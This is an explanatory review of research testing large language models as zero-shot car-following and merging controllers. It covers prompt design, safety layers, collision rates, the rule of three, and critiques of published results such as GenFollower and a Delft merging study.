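# Large language models as zero-shot controllers for car-following: the evidence and the safety questions

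## Car-following, and how a prompted language model is put in charge of it

Car-following is the task of controlling a vehicle's speed so that it keeps a safe and comfortable distance from the vehicle ahead. Engineers have modeled it mathematically since the 1950s, and carmakers have sold systems that automate it since the 1990s. In the last few years, some researchers have tried using a large language model as the controller. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the ones used here are general-purpose models with no special training in driving. Software describes the traffic situation to the model in words and numbers, the model replies with a speed or an acceleration, and the vehicle carries it out.

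Conventional driver models often need adapting to each new kind of situation, whereas one general-purpose language model might handle many of them without any fitting, as Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) point out in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*. A language model can also explain each command in plain language, which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) count among its main advantages in *GenFollower*, an early test of language-model car-following on recorded driving. However, in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) describe them as slow, random in their output and prone to plausible errors, with no stability properties of their own. Each of these weaknesses is a hazard when one car is closing on another at speed.

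### Gap, headway and time to collision

The vehicle ahead is the lead vehicle, or leader, and the controlled vehicle behind it is the follower. The gap is the distance in metres from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. Many papers call this distance "spacing". *CoMAL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses "headway", which is easily confused with time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed, in seconds. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's.

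Suppose the follower drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the leader at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a gap of 30 m. The time headway is 30/20 = 1.5 s. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the TTC is 30/5 = 6 s.

These two times measure different dangers. If both cars drove at 20 m/s with 5 m between them, the TTC would be infinite, but the headway would be only a quarter of a second, and the follower would have almost no time to respond if the leader braked. The TTC also holds only if neither vehicle changes speed. If the leader in the worked example brakes at 5 m/s² while the follower holds its speed, the time to collision falls from six seconds to 2.6.

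A collision happens when the gap reaches zero. The collision rate is the fraction of test runs that contain a collision. It means little without the length of a run, since a 1% rate in 15-second runs implies much more frequent collisions than a 1% rate in hour-long runs.

### How conventional controllers do it

The usual yardstick for a new controller is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. In its common form it computes the follower's acceleration as

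a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | follower's speed | 20 m/s |
| Δv | closing speed | 5 m/s |
| s | gap | 30 m |
| v₀ | speed the follower would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| T | time headway it aims for | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | gap it leaves when standing still | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
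| b | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |

The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an open road, where the car accelerates fully from a standstill and its acceleration falls to zero as its speed approaches v₀. The last term, for braking, compares the actual gap s with a desired gap s\*. Because it is squared, it grows quickly once s is smaller than s\*. The desired gap includes a standstill distance, a part that grows with speed, and a part that grows with the closing speed.

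In the worked situation (v/v₀)⁴ is 0.20. The desired gap is 2 + 30 + 40.8 = 72.8 m, so (s\*/s)² is (72.8/30)² = 5.89. The acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 5.89, or about −5.1 m/s².

That is more than three times the "comfortable" braking value and far more than the laws of motion require. If the leader keeps its speed, a steady deceleration of 0.42 m/s² would be just enough to avoid touching it. An IDM follower approaching from far behind would have started to slow much earlier; at a gap of 60 m and the same speeds, the formula already gives −0.7 m/s². A gap of 30 m with 5 m/s of closing speed is more typical when a car has just cut in, which is the example *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction* (2026) gives of IDM exceeding comfortable braking. Treiber and colleagues designed the formula to brake harder than necessary in emergencies in order to bring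 them back under control. The hard braking does not last; once the follower has slowed to 15 m/s with, say, 27 m of gap left, the formula gives a slight acceleration of 0.1 m/s².

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), the production system that keeps a set speed or a set distance behind the vehicle ahead, does the same job in a similar way. A radar, lidar or camera measures the distance. In the typical arrangement described in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026), an upper controller compares the measured gap with the desired one and computes an acceleration, and a lower controller turns that into throttle or brake. Most systems aim for a constant time headway, for which the standard ISO 15622 gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2 s (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*).

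The upper controller commonly adds three weighted terms, for the error in the gap, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. With a desired headway of 1.5 s, the desired gap in the worked situation is exactly 30 m, so the error is zero and only the rate of change counts. If that term has a weight of 0.2, a representative value from Ben Othmane and colleagues, the controller commands 1 m/s² of braking. Held until the speeds match, that braking would use up 12.5 m of the 30 m gap. Two respectable controllers therefore give commands that differ by a factor of five at the same instant, and both avoid the collision. Because there is no single correct command against which to mark a language model's answer, most of the evidence has to come from what happens over many seconds of driving.

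### From measured state to brake command

The loop through a language model has more stages. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) fully documents the loop it used to let a model drive up to 22 cars on a simulated ring road.

For each decision, the software first collects the follower's speed, the gap, the leader's speed, the closing speed, the time to collision (TTC) and whether the leader's brake light is on, together with ten earlier readings from the past five seconds. These numbers can be exact in a simulator, but in a real car they come from sensors, with noise and delay.

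A template then turns the readings into text. For the worked situation it would list a speed of 72.0 km/h, a gap of 30.00 m, a leader at 54.0 km/h, a relative speed of +18.0 km/h and a TTC of 6.00 s. It adds a written warning when the TTC is below two seconds, and a stronger one when it is below one second. The prompt also includes a fixed instruction in Chinese, which tells the model to act as a steady driver with a target speed of roughly 30 km/h, forbids it to hit the leader and poses a few questions to consider before answering. Because this engineering supplies the TTC and any warning, the model has less to work out than if it received only two speeds and a distance.

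The model now generates its answer piece by piece. The prompt specifies a fixed format so that software can use the answer, here JSON, a standard way of writing named fields as text. Qi and Guan ask for a passage of reasoning, a choice of action (adjust the speed, adjust the gap or hold steady), a change in target speed between −2 and +2 m/s, a change in desired gap, and a one-sentence justification. Models usually pick each piece of text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same situation can produce different commands.

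Next a program has to extract the command and decide whether it is usable. Mohammad and colleagues simulated two cars merging into one lane, aiming to imitate human drivers rather than build a product. They asked the model for a list of 20 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each fifth of a second over the next four seconds, and their software checked the list's length and range. When an answer failed the check, the car kept following the most recent valid plan. Du and Chan's general model likewise keeps the last value in force when a call fails or times out. This is harmless on an empty road, but in the worked situation a leftover command to hold speed shrinks the gap by 5 m every second. A format check also catches only malformed answers, so "Accelerate at 1 m/s²" would pass even six seconds from impact. For this reason, Du and Chan model a wrong but valid answer as a disturbance to the system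 instead of a missing signal.

The next step is to convert the model's output into an acceleration. Mohammad and colleagues multiply each number by 2.5 m/s². Qi and Guan divide the model's speed change by the half-second until the next decision, so a change of −2 m/s becomes −4 m/s² before any limit applies.

The process then repeats. The time between commands, called the decision cycle, is 0.5 s for Qi and Guan and 1 s for Mohammad and colleagues, whose cars carry out only the first second of each four-second plan before the model makes a new one. Both figures are in simulated time. A simulator can pause its clock while the model computes, and Qi and Guan estimate that a run of 300 simulated seconds with all 22 cars took 10 to 15 hours.

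Traffic on a real road does not pause while the model computes. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), vision-language models, which take images as well as text, drove a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot. The car could keep moving while the model computed, and each new command replaced the one still running. A late command is based on conditions that have since changed. In the worked example, the follower travels 40 m during a two-second delay and the gap shrinks to 20 m, but the model's command is still based on a gap of 30 m.

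### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned

A zero-shot controller works from the prompt alone, with no worked examples and no training on the task. Few-shot prompting adds some solved cases to the prompt, such as traffic situations paired with good commands, without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples. Chen and colleagues did this with 50 instances of recorded car-following, in addition to their zero-shot tests.

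Examples help more when the prompt leaves more for the model to infer. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) tested several models on a related task, inferring from a user's command which driving style the user wanted. Adding retrieved examples to the prompt raised average accuracy from 93.6% to 97.0% when the command named the style, and by 10.2 percentage points when the command only hinted at it.

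A zero-shot controller can still be given driving rules in its prompt. The prompt in *GenFollower*, for example, includes the rule that the follower's speed should be zero when the gap is under one metre. The results of such a controller are therefore partly due to the person who wrote the rules, and a prompt without them would make a different controller.

### How much of the driving the model does

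Researchers call very different arrangements "LLM-driven". In the most direct one, the model sets a speed or acceleration and the vehicle carries it out. Mohammad and colleagues' merging cars work this way, and the only limit is a cap of 2.5 m/s² on both acceleration and braking. If the model outputs +1 m/s² in the worked example, the follower speeds up toward the car in front.

Qi and Guan put a safety layer between the model and the car, using conventional code to limit or override the model's commands. Their model commands a change in target speed. The layer suits a track at about 30 km/h, but applying its rules to the worked situation shows how such a layer operates. A request for −2 m/s, which converts to −4 m/s², is reduced to −2.5 m/s² because the layer permits harder braking only when the gap is below 5 m or the TTC is below 2 s. A mistaken request for +2 m/s would result in +3 m/s²,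 and the layer would not replace it with braking until the gap was under 2.5 m and shrinking. The protection a safety layer gives therefore depends on its thresholds.

The model has the smallest role in *CoMAL*, where it sets only the desired speed v₀, the maximum acceleration a and the standstill gap s₀, and a conventional controller, IDM, computes the acceleration. If the model picks a dangerously high v₀ of 40 m/s in the worked situation, the formula still gives −5.0 m/s², only slightly weaker braking than before, because the braking term outweighs the other terms. Qi and Guan describe IDM in this role as a filter that smooths out random variation between the model's answers. They suspect that *CoMAL*'s design is less vulnerable to such variation than their own, but have not compared the two on the same track.

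Du and Chan find the same ordering across robotics and industrial control, with guarantees weakening as the language model gets closer to the fast control loop. A collision-free run in which IDM did the braking is therefore mostly evidence about IDM.

### What the tests measure

The easiest way to test a follower is to have the leader repeat a recorded trajectory. Hou, Kusari and Lin (2024) tested five conventional models this way in *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*. They reconstructed the paths of lead vehicles from radar recordings of congested traffic in Michigan, then computed, ten times per simulated second, where each model would have put the follower. The leader in such a test never reacts to the follower. This matters little on a single lane, because the car in front responds mainly to what lies ahead of it, but it would matter a lot in a merge,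 where the two drivers respond to each other.

In a closed-loop test, the controller's commands determine its next situation. If it brakes too late, its next decision starts from a smaller gap, so small errors can build up into a collision. In an open-loop test, the software returns the follower to its recorded position at every step, so the error doesn't affect later steps. Replay tests come in both forms, but only the closed-loop form can yield a meaningful collision rate.

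Tests with a single follower don't show what happens further back. When a leader slows briefly, the car behind may slow a little less or a little more, and so may the next one. A line of vehicles has string stability if a disturbance does not grow as it passes back along the line. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on deriving car-following formulas by machine search, measures this by dividing the largest speed disturbance at the rear of the line by the one at the front. The disturbance dies out if the ratio is below 1 and grows into a stop-and-go wave if it is above 1. Production systems can fail this test. Korbmacher and colleagues cite an experiment with eight ACC cars in which a disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph, a ratio of about 3.

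IDM scored 1.72 in *NOVA*'s test, but the result depends on the settings and even on the speed. Korbmacher and colleagues give the standard condition that a small disturbance does not grow if f_v² − f_l² is at least 2f_s, where f_s, f_v and f_l measure how strongly the acceleration responds to a small change in the gap, the follower's speed and the leader's speed, respectively. For IDM with the parameters of the worked example, in steady traffic at 20 m/s, f_v² − f_l² is 0.107 and 2f_s is 0.090, so disturbances fade. At 10 m/s the figures are 0.202 and 0.231, so disturbances grow. A language model has no formula from which to calculate f_s, f_v and f_l, so testers have to estimate them by experiment, or have the model drive a line of cars and watch whether disturbances grow.

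A test without a collision does not show that the collision probability is zero. If that probability is p in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the collision probability after n trials with no collision. This result is known as the rule of three.

A hundred trials without a collision are thus consistent with a collision probability as high as 3% per trial. If each trial lasts 15 seconds, that is one collision in a little over eight minutes of driving. Lowering this upper bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a collision.

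The rule is common in drug research. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. For driving, the trials must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the car will be used. Ten runs of one scenario that produce nearly identical answers provide little more evidence than one run. A hundred calm minutes behind a steady leader put no bound on what the controller does when the leader brakes hard.

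## Tests on recorded driving

In July 2024 Chen and colleagues published *GenFollower*, which they describe as the first large language model designed for car-following. It consists of GPT-4 and a prompt. They had it follow recorded lead vehicles, compared the gaps it kept with those kept by the real following vehicles, and counted collisions.

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Dataset, collected by Waymo's self-driving cars, and the car-following in them is mostly slow city driving. *FollowNet*, a benchmark that some of the same researchers published in 2023, contains 1,440 car-following events from this dataset. Chen and colleagues picked 100 of these events at random, each 15 seconds long. Every half-second, the model receives the gap between the cars, their speeds and the difference in speed, each as eight readings from the past four seconds. It outputs the speed the follower should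 have half a second later.

### A prompt with driving rules in it

The fixed part of the prompt describes the model as a "mature driving assistant" and gives it rules. The gap must stay positive. When the gap is below 2.5 m, the follower must be slower than the leader, and below 1 m the follower's speed must be zero. The model should avoid abrupt changes of speed, but safety comes before comfort.

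The changing part of the prompt contains the readings and lays out the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues print one step in full. Over the eight readings, the gap has grown from 9.1 m to 11.6 m. The follower is now at 7.6 m/s and the leader at 8.0 m/s. The prompt defines relative speed as the leader's speed minus the follower's, so a positive value means the gap is growing. The relative speed was 0.5 m/s at the last reading and is now 0.4 m/s. The new gap is the old one plus the 0.5 s time step multiplied by the average relative speed: 11.6 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 11.8 m.

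The model returned a speed of 7.8 m/s, which requires an acceleration of 0.4 m/s². This command is sensible because, if the leader holds its speed, the gap grows by another 0.15 m and the time headway stays at about 1.5 s.

The explanation that came with it is partly wrong. It describes the follower as "slowly closing the gap", when the leader is faster and the gap is opening. It also gives the leader's speed as 8.1 m/s, which is half a second out of date. It suggests speeding up slightly to keep a consistent distance, which suits the real situation better than the closing gap it describes. Chen and colleagues offer this output as an example of the model's interpretability. The errors are harmless 11.8 m behind a faster car, but they could matter a great deal 4 m behind a slower one. Testing whether such explanations have any bearing on the command requires experiments that change the input.

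Finally, software extracts the speed from the answer and adjusts it if necessary to meet "physical constraints and safety protocols". Chen and colleagues do not specify these limits or report how often the software changed a speed.

### Accuracy and collisions

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean squared error (MSE) of the gap, which is the squared difference between the simulated and recorded gaps, averaged over time and events. The square root of the MSE gives a typical error in metres.

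The researchers compared the language models with five controllers that they had fitted to recorded driving. Two are formulas, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the older Gazis-Herman-Rothery model (GHR). The other three are a plain neural network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is built for sequences, and a controller trained with DDPG, a method that learns by trial and error from a reward.

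| Controller | MSE of gap (m²) | Typical error (m) | Events with a collision | "Minimum TTC" (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt only | 20.14 | 4.5 | 0% | 88.34 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 25.69 | 5.1 | 8% | 74.31 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 22.44 | 4.7 | 6% | 71.55 |
| Neural network | 14.21 | 3.8 | 30% | 33.69 |
| LSTM | 15.68 | 4.0 | 2% | 95.36 |
| DDPG | 35.85 | 6.0 | 0% | 162.21 |
| IDM | 37.25 | 6.1 | 0% | 60.36 |
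| GHR | 50.22 | 7.1 | 0% | 71.50 |

GPT-4 matched the real followers most closely among the four controllers that never hit the leader, without any training on driving data. However, it had more information than IDM. Following the procedure in *FollowNet*, Chen and colleagues gave IDM a single set of parameters to represent the average driver, whereas GPT-4's early prompts in each event showed how that particular driver had been driving, including how much room the driver liked to leave.

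The two most accurate controllers in the table both had collisions. This can happen because the MSE counts errors in either direction equally. Suppose the recorded gap is 3 m, as it might be in a queue. A follower 3.5 m too far forward has hit the leader, with a squared error of about 12 m². A follower 7 m too far back is in no danger, but its squared error is 49 m². The neural network was trained only to match the recorded gap, so its training did not favor the safer error. DDPG's reward included a penalty for collisions, and DDPG had no collisions.

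Matching human drivers closely is not always desirable. In the Michigan recordings that Hou and colleagues used, one driver stopped just over half a metre behind the car in front. A controller that followed *GenFollower*'s rules would have had to stop farther back, which would have lowered its measured accuracy.

The 30% figure for the neural network looks doubtful. In *FollowNet*, a network of the same kind hit the leader in 10 of the 216 Waymo test events, or 4.6%. If Chen and colleagues drew their 100 events from those 216, the same network could not have had 30 collisions, though they may have retrained it. They may also have mixed up the units, since *FollowNet* gives its rates per thousand, but then the LSTM's figure of 2 would mean a fifth of a collision in 100 events. The general pattern does not depend on this figure, because *FollowNet* found it across five driving datasets.

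### How much of the result belongs to the model

The rules in the prompt cannot by themselves explain why GPT-4 had no collisions, since GPT-3.5 hit the lead vehicle in eight events under the same approach. If the two models were equally likely to crash, the chance that all eight collisions would involve GPT-3.5 is only 1 in 256, so the stronger model did contribute to the result. GPT-3.5's collisions also imply that the post-processing did not reliably brake in emergencies. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 50 examples reduced its collisions from eight to six, a difference small enough to be chance.

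But avoiding collisions in these events does not seem to have been very hard, since three of the five conventional controllers also did it. Even a follower that copied the leader's speed half a second late would lose only half a metre of gap for every 1 m/s the leader slowed. If the leader in the sample step stopped dead from 8 m/s, such a follower would use up 4 m of its 11.8 m gap. Chen and colleagues did not test a rule this simple, or ordinary code with the same rules as the prompt. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much GPT-4's judgment added to safety.

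The one-metre rule has a further problem. The model outputs a speed, and the gap formula uses it directly. A follower that goes from 7.6 m/s to zero in half a second is braking at 15 m/s², roughly one and a half times what an ordinary car can do on a dry road. Unless the post-processing excluded such stops, some of the avoided collisions may have depended on impossible braking.

### Whether the predictions were fed back

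Qi and Guan classify *GenFollower* as an open-loop predictor in their review of earlier work. If that were right, *GenFollower*'s collision rate would mean very little.

However, the method and the numbers both indicate a closed-loop test. Chen and colleagues compute each new gap from the previous gap and the two speeds, and put the result into the next prompt. They also count collisions in the "simulated behavior". The size of the errors is stronger evidence, because errors of 4.5 m could hardly arise in half a second. By the paper's own formula, an error of 1 m/s in one predicted speed shifts the next gap by only 0.25 m. If the software had put the follower back in its recorded position at every step, GPT-4's typical speed error would have had to be 18 m/s, or 65 km/h, in slow city traffic. The errors must therefore have built up over many steps.

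### What no collisions in 100 events can show

One hundred 15-second events make 25 minutes of driving. If the first four seconds of each event only supplied the history, the model was in control for about 18 minutes and made about 2,200 decisions. By the rule of three, seeing no collisions in 100 events is compatible with a collision in up to about 3% of such events.

Short events can also hide a slow drift toward the leader. *FollowNet* repeated its tests on German highway recordings with events of 30 seconds instead of 15. The LSTM's collision rate rose from 0.4% to 7.1%, and the plain network's from 4.0% to 8.6%. The longer events were a different, smaller sample, so the extra time may not account for the whole increase. Still, results from 15-second runs are weak evidence about even a minute of driving.

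The choice of events also matters. *FollowNet* kept only stretches in which the follower had the same leader for at least 15 seconds. This excludes the moment when another car cuts in and the controller has to react quickly because the gap is suddenly too small.

The leader in a recording also brakes only as hard as it did on the day. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) avoids this limitation by using simulation. The software copies the simulated scene at a chosen instant and makes the leader in the copy brake at a set rate. The paper generated 4,200 of these branches from 700 scenarios. In a pilot run, IDM followers with default settings never hit the leader, because those settings keep very long gaps. The paper therefore warns that a follower with built-in collision avoidance can make a situation look safer than it would be with a real driver.

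The "minimum TTC" of 88 seconds can't be a true minimum. At a gap of 10 m, it would mean that the follower never approached the leader faster than 0.11 m/s, about a tenth of walking pace. TTC falls to zero in a collision, yet the table lists 34 seconds for a neural network that crashed repeatedly, and *FollowNet* reports 36 seconds for the network with ten Waymo collisions. The numbers are probably averages of some kind. Moments when the two speeds almost match can easily inflate an average, because the TTC then runs into hundreds of seconds.

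Chen and colleagues nevertheless read DDPG's 162 seconds as an "extensive warning time". The column is best left out of any judgment about safety.

### Conventional models on the same kind of test

Conventional controllers have been tested on much more replayed traffic. *FollowNet* has about 12,100 test events across all its datasets, and IDM, GHR and DDPG had no collisions in any of them. The upper bound on their collision rate is therefore roughly one in 4,000 events, compared with one in 33 for GPT-4. The neural network had 464 collisions and the LSTM had 343.

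Not every formula is safe, though. Hou and colleagues tested five on 60 recorded sequences of real congestion, a little over two hours in total. Three had no collisions: IDM, an ACC model derived from IDM, and the older Gipps model, which computes a safe speed from stopping distances. The other two each hit the car ahead in two sequences. One of these, the Optimal Velocity Model, calculates a suitable speed for the current gap, then accelerates or brakes in proportion to the difference between that speed and the car's actual speed. It has no term for how fast the gap is closing.

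The Full Velocity Difference Model includes a term for closing speed, the part of the model that matters most in an emergency, but it still crashed. Hou and colleagues had tuned each formula to reproduce the gaps that drivers kept in the recordings. Fast approaches were rare in that data, so the tuning pushed the weight of the closing speed down to 0.001, the lowest value allowed. At that weight, closing in at 5 m/s adds only 0.005 m/s² of braking.

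Any controller chosen by its accuracy on ordinary recordings carries this risk, including a language model whose prompt researchers revise until the gaps between cars look right. An engineer can at least find and correct the formula's weight of 0.001, but a prompted language model has no such number to inspect.

### Other language models on recorded traffic

*GenFollower*'s good accuracy was not typical of prompted models at the time. *LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied a related task, predicting whether a car on a German highway would change lanes and where it would be over the next four seconds. It compared the open model Llama-2-13b-chat before and after fine-tuning on 144,000 examples.

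| | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-change prediction (F1 score, best is 1) | 0.210 | 0.971 |
| Error along the road at 4 s | 63.4 m | 0.66 m |
| Error across the road at 4 s | 1.41 m | 0.21 m |

The zero-shot results are very poor. The test set was evenly divided among keeping the lane, moving left and moving right, so random guessing would score about 0.33. A position forecast that assumes constant speed would miss by only 3.2 m if the car were accelerating at 0.4 m/s², the level above which Peng and colleagues label acceleration as notable. Because the error measure squares each miss, a few very inaccurate answers could account for much of the 63 m error.

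The comparison with *GenFollower* is only rough, because Llama-2-13b was a far weaker model than GPT-4 and had to predict the next four seconds at once, while GPT-4 received a fresh situation every half-second with the arithmetic laid out. The *GenFollower* result is now old and is little guide to what current models could do, but it shows that zero-shot success with one model and one prompt does not necessarily carry over to another.

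In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) report what appears to be the most recent replay test to score an untrained language model. They used DeepSeek V2.5, a 2024 model, mainly to generate examples for training a small network. Their prompt was much less prescriptive than *GenFollower*'s. They asked the model for safe driving and plausible accelerations, and gave it only the current speed, gap and relative speed.

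To save on costs, Wang and colleagues ran the language model itself on just 25 stretches of driving on a California freeway, each 15 seconds long. Its typical gap error was 4.06 m. An IDM fitted to traffic from the same road had an error of 4.77 m, but that was on the full test set, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The small network's error was 3.78 m on the 25 stretches and 5.44 m on the full set, so the 25 were evidently easier. The paper does not give a collision count for the language model, and a count from six minutes of driving would have revealed little.

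Their results for other controllers also show that lower error doesn't always mean fewer collisions. When they fitted IDM to data from one Los Angeles freeway and tested it on all three of their datasets, its error rose to 13.6 m but it had no collisions. A neural network fitted to the same freeway had an error of 8.1 m and 127 collisions.

Wang and colleagues also report a case in which DeepSeek miscalculated the time to collision and commanded braking at 5 m/s². They asked it the same question five times, and the other four answers were a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s². Taking the majority answer removes an error like this but requires five calls to the model for every command. It would not correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

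Such a mistake would barely affect the results of a replay test. The follower would drop back a few metres and its accuracy would get slightly worse, but the collision count would stay at zero. On a road, there would usually be another car behind the follower that could run into it.

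## Simulations with one or two model-driven cars

Unlike a recorded leader, the other vehicle in a simulator can react. The tester can also choose the starting conditions, including ones that lead to a crash unless a driver acts. Errors accumulate as they do in a closed-loop replay test, but they also affect what the other driver does next. If one driver hesitates, the other may hesitate too or go first.

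The most thorough experiment of this kind is the merging study by Mohammad and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. The two cars start on separate roads, so this is not pure car-following. But each model controls only its car's acceleration, as a follower would, because the cars need no steering.

### Two cars and one merge point

Two roads of equal priority join into one, and each car comes out of a tunnel on the approach. The 11 starting conditions combine a speed difference (none, or 0.8 m/s either way) with a projected head start, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. The head start is always less than a car length, so the cars collide if neither driver does anything.

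Mohammad and colleagues tested two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them on the task. In each trial, two copies of the same model drove the two cars. Once per simulated second, each copy received both cars' speeds, the distances to the other car and to the merge point, two seconds of history and its own previous plan. It returned a choice to merge first or yield, a short rationale and a four-second plan of accelerations. Each model drove 110 trials, ten per condition. The human data came from about 990 trials in which pairs of people did the same task in a driving simulator.

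| | Human pairs | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Mean gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Typical deviation from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's averages are close to the human ones, but it crashed in 28 of 110 trials. The mean gap excludes the worst cases, the trials that ended in a collision. If each collision counted as a gap of zero, Gemini's mean would fall to 2.9 m and the human mean to 3.7 m. Even the lower mean would not show that a quarter of Gemini's trials ended in a crash.

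o3 kept much larger gaps and never crashed. By the rule of three, its true collision rate could still be as high as 2.7%, only just below the human rate. The human rate is also an easy standard to beat, since real drivers do not crash in one merge out of 35. People in a simulator risk no injury, and Mooi (2026), in *Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?*, the master's thesis behind the study, cites field research in which drivers at similar speeds accepted gaps of about 10 m. On that evidence o3's caution is closer to real driving than the human data are.

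The collision rates are also harder to interpret because copies of the same model drive both cars. When the cars start level and at equal speed, both copies receive the same prompt, which does not identify the road each car is on. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would drive both cars identically, and unless both stopped, they would reach the merge point together. Only randomness in the models' output makes the cars behave differently. Car-following does not have this problem, because the follower is responsible for keeping its distance. Some of Gemini's collisions may therefore have occurred because its two copies failed to settle which car would go first, and its 25% collision rate does not predict how often it would hit a car it was following.

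### How the models used relative speed

Closing speed is the most important input for a follower in an emergency, so it matters whether the models used speed sensibly. Mohammad and colleagues fitted an equation for the probability p that the left car merges first:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁h + β₂Δv,

where h is the left car's projected head start in metres and Δv is how much faster it starts, in m/s.

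| | β₀ | β₁ (head start) | β₂ (relative speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | −0.30 | 1.11 | −3.30 |
| o3 | 0.44 | 1.11 | −0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.50 | 2.12 |

Suppose both cars are due at the merge point at the same moment and the left one is 0.8 m/s faster. According to the fitted equations, the left car goes first 5% of the time with human drivers, 50% with o3 and 86% with Gemini.

The human figure makes sense because a faster car due to arrive at the same moment must be farther back, and people mostly let the car in front go first.

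Mohammad and colleagues conclude that neither model reproduces the human response to relative speed, and suggest that text descriptions may not support this kind of reasoning. Mooi goes further and describes o3's strategy as driven by distance, with relative speed playing no significant part, which would be alarming in a following car.

The equation does not show that o3 ignored speed, because the projected head start already depends on both cars' speeds. A driver who looked only at the present distance would favor the car in front, as people did, and would have a strongly negative β₂. o3's β₂ is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value expected of a driver who worked out which car would arrive first. o3 therefore probably used the speeds, and followed the calculated order of arrival more closely than people do. Gemini gave speed more weight than the order of arrival justifies.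 In its equation, being 0.8 m/s faster counts as much as a head start of 3.4 m.

None of this tests a fast approach. At a closing speed of 0.8 m/s, a 10 m gap takes 12.5 seconds to close, which leaves time for a dozen decisions. A controller could handle speed differences this small well and still brake too late behind a car that is 5 m/s slower.

### What the prompt contributed

Mooi developed the prompt on a cheaper model, GPT-4.1. The starting version contained little more than the positions, the speeds, the shape of the road and the required output format. Mooi then tried additions one at a time.

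| Prompt given to GPT-4.1 | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|
| Bare version | 70.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 39.1% |
| With distances and speeds relative to the car | 54.5% |
| With memory of recent actions and plans | 67.3% |
| With an account of how people balance risk | 70.0% |
| With several options to weigh up | 74.5% |
| With a description of the model's role | 80.0% |
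| With driving rules | 86.4% |
| With an account of how people use the pedals | 89.1% |
| With a target speed | 99.1% |

Collisions became more frequent when the model was given driving rules, which told it to avoid collisions, keep two seconds behind the other car and drive at the speed limit when safe. One possible reason is the speed-limit rule, because adding a target speed alone had an even worse effect. With only a target speed added, the car's speed typically stayed within 0.02 m/s of its starting value, and in this experiment two cars that hold their speed always collide.

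Mooi kept the target speed in the final prompt anyway, because without one a car can satisfy every safety instruction by stopping. It also includes the relative distances, the memory, the step-by-step reasoning and four general instructions: avoid collisions, behave like a human, keep an appropriate distance and keep reassessing the situation.

o3 received only this finished prompt and variants of it. Without results for o3 on the bare prompt or GPT-4.1 on the finished one, there is no way to tell how much of the clean record belongs to the model and how much to the prompt. The contrast with Gemini is easier to interpret. Both models had the same prompt, and neither was the model on which Mooi had developed it, so the difference between no collisions and 28 comes from the models.

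Mohammad and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time.

| Part removed | o3: trials with a collision | Gemini 2.5 Pro: trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25.45% |
| Two-second history | 2.73% | 38.18% |
| Previous plan | 2.73% | 16.36% |
| Instruction to avoid collisions | 3.64% | 30.91% |
| Instruction to behave like a human | 1.82% | 14.55% |
| Instruction to keep a distance | 0.91% | 26.36% |
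| Instruction to reassess | 0.91% | 27.27% |
| Choice between merging first and yielding | 0.91% | 38.18% |

o3 had at least one collision after every removal from the prompt, and it had the most when the instruction to avoid collisions was removed. Two of the same removals made Gemini safer. Mohammad and colleagues take this as evidence that the parts of a prompt affect each model differently and that a good prompt for one model does not transfer to another.

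The collision counts are weaker evidence for this than the table makes them look. The paper reports 55 trials per variant, but o3's percentages are only possible with 110, in which case each represents one to four collisions. None of the single changes is large enough to rule out chance, not even Gemini's fall from 25% to 15%. The difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance.

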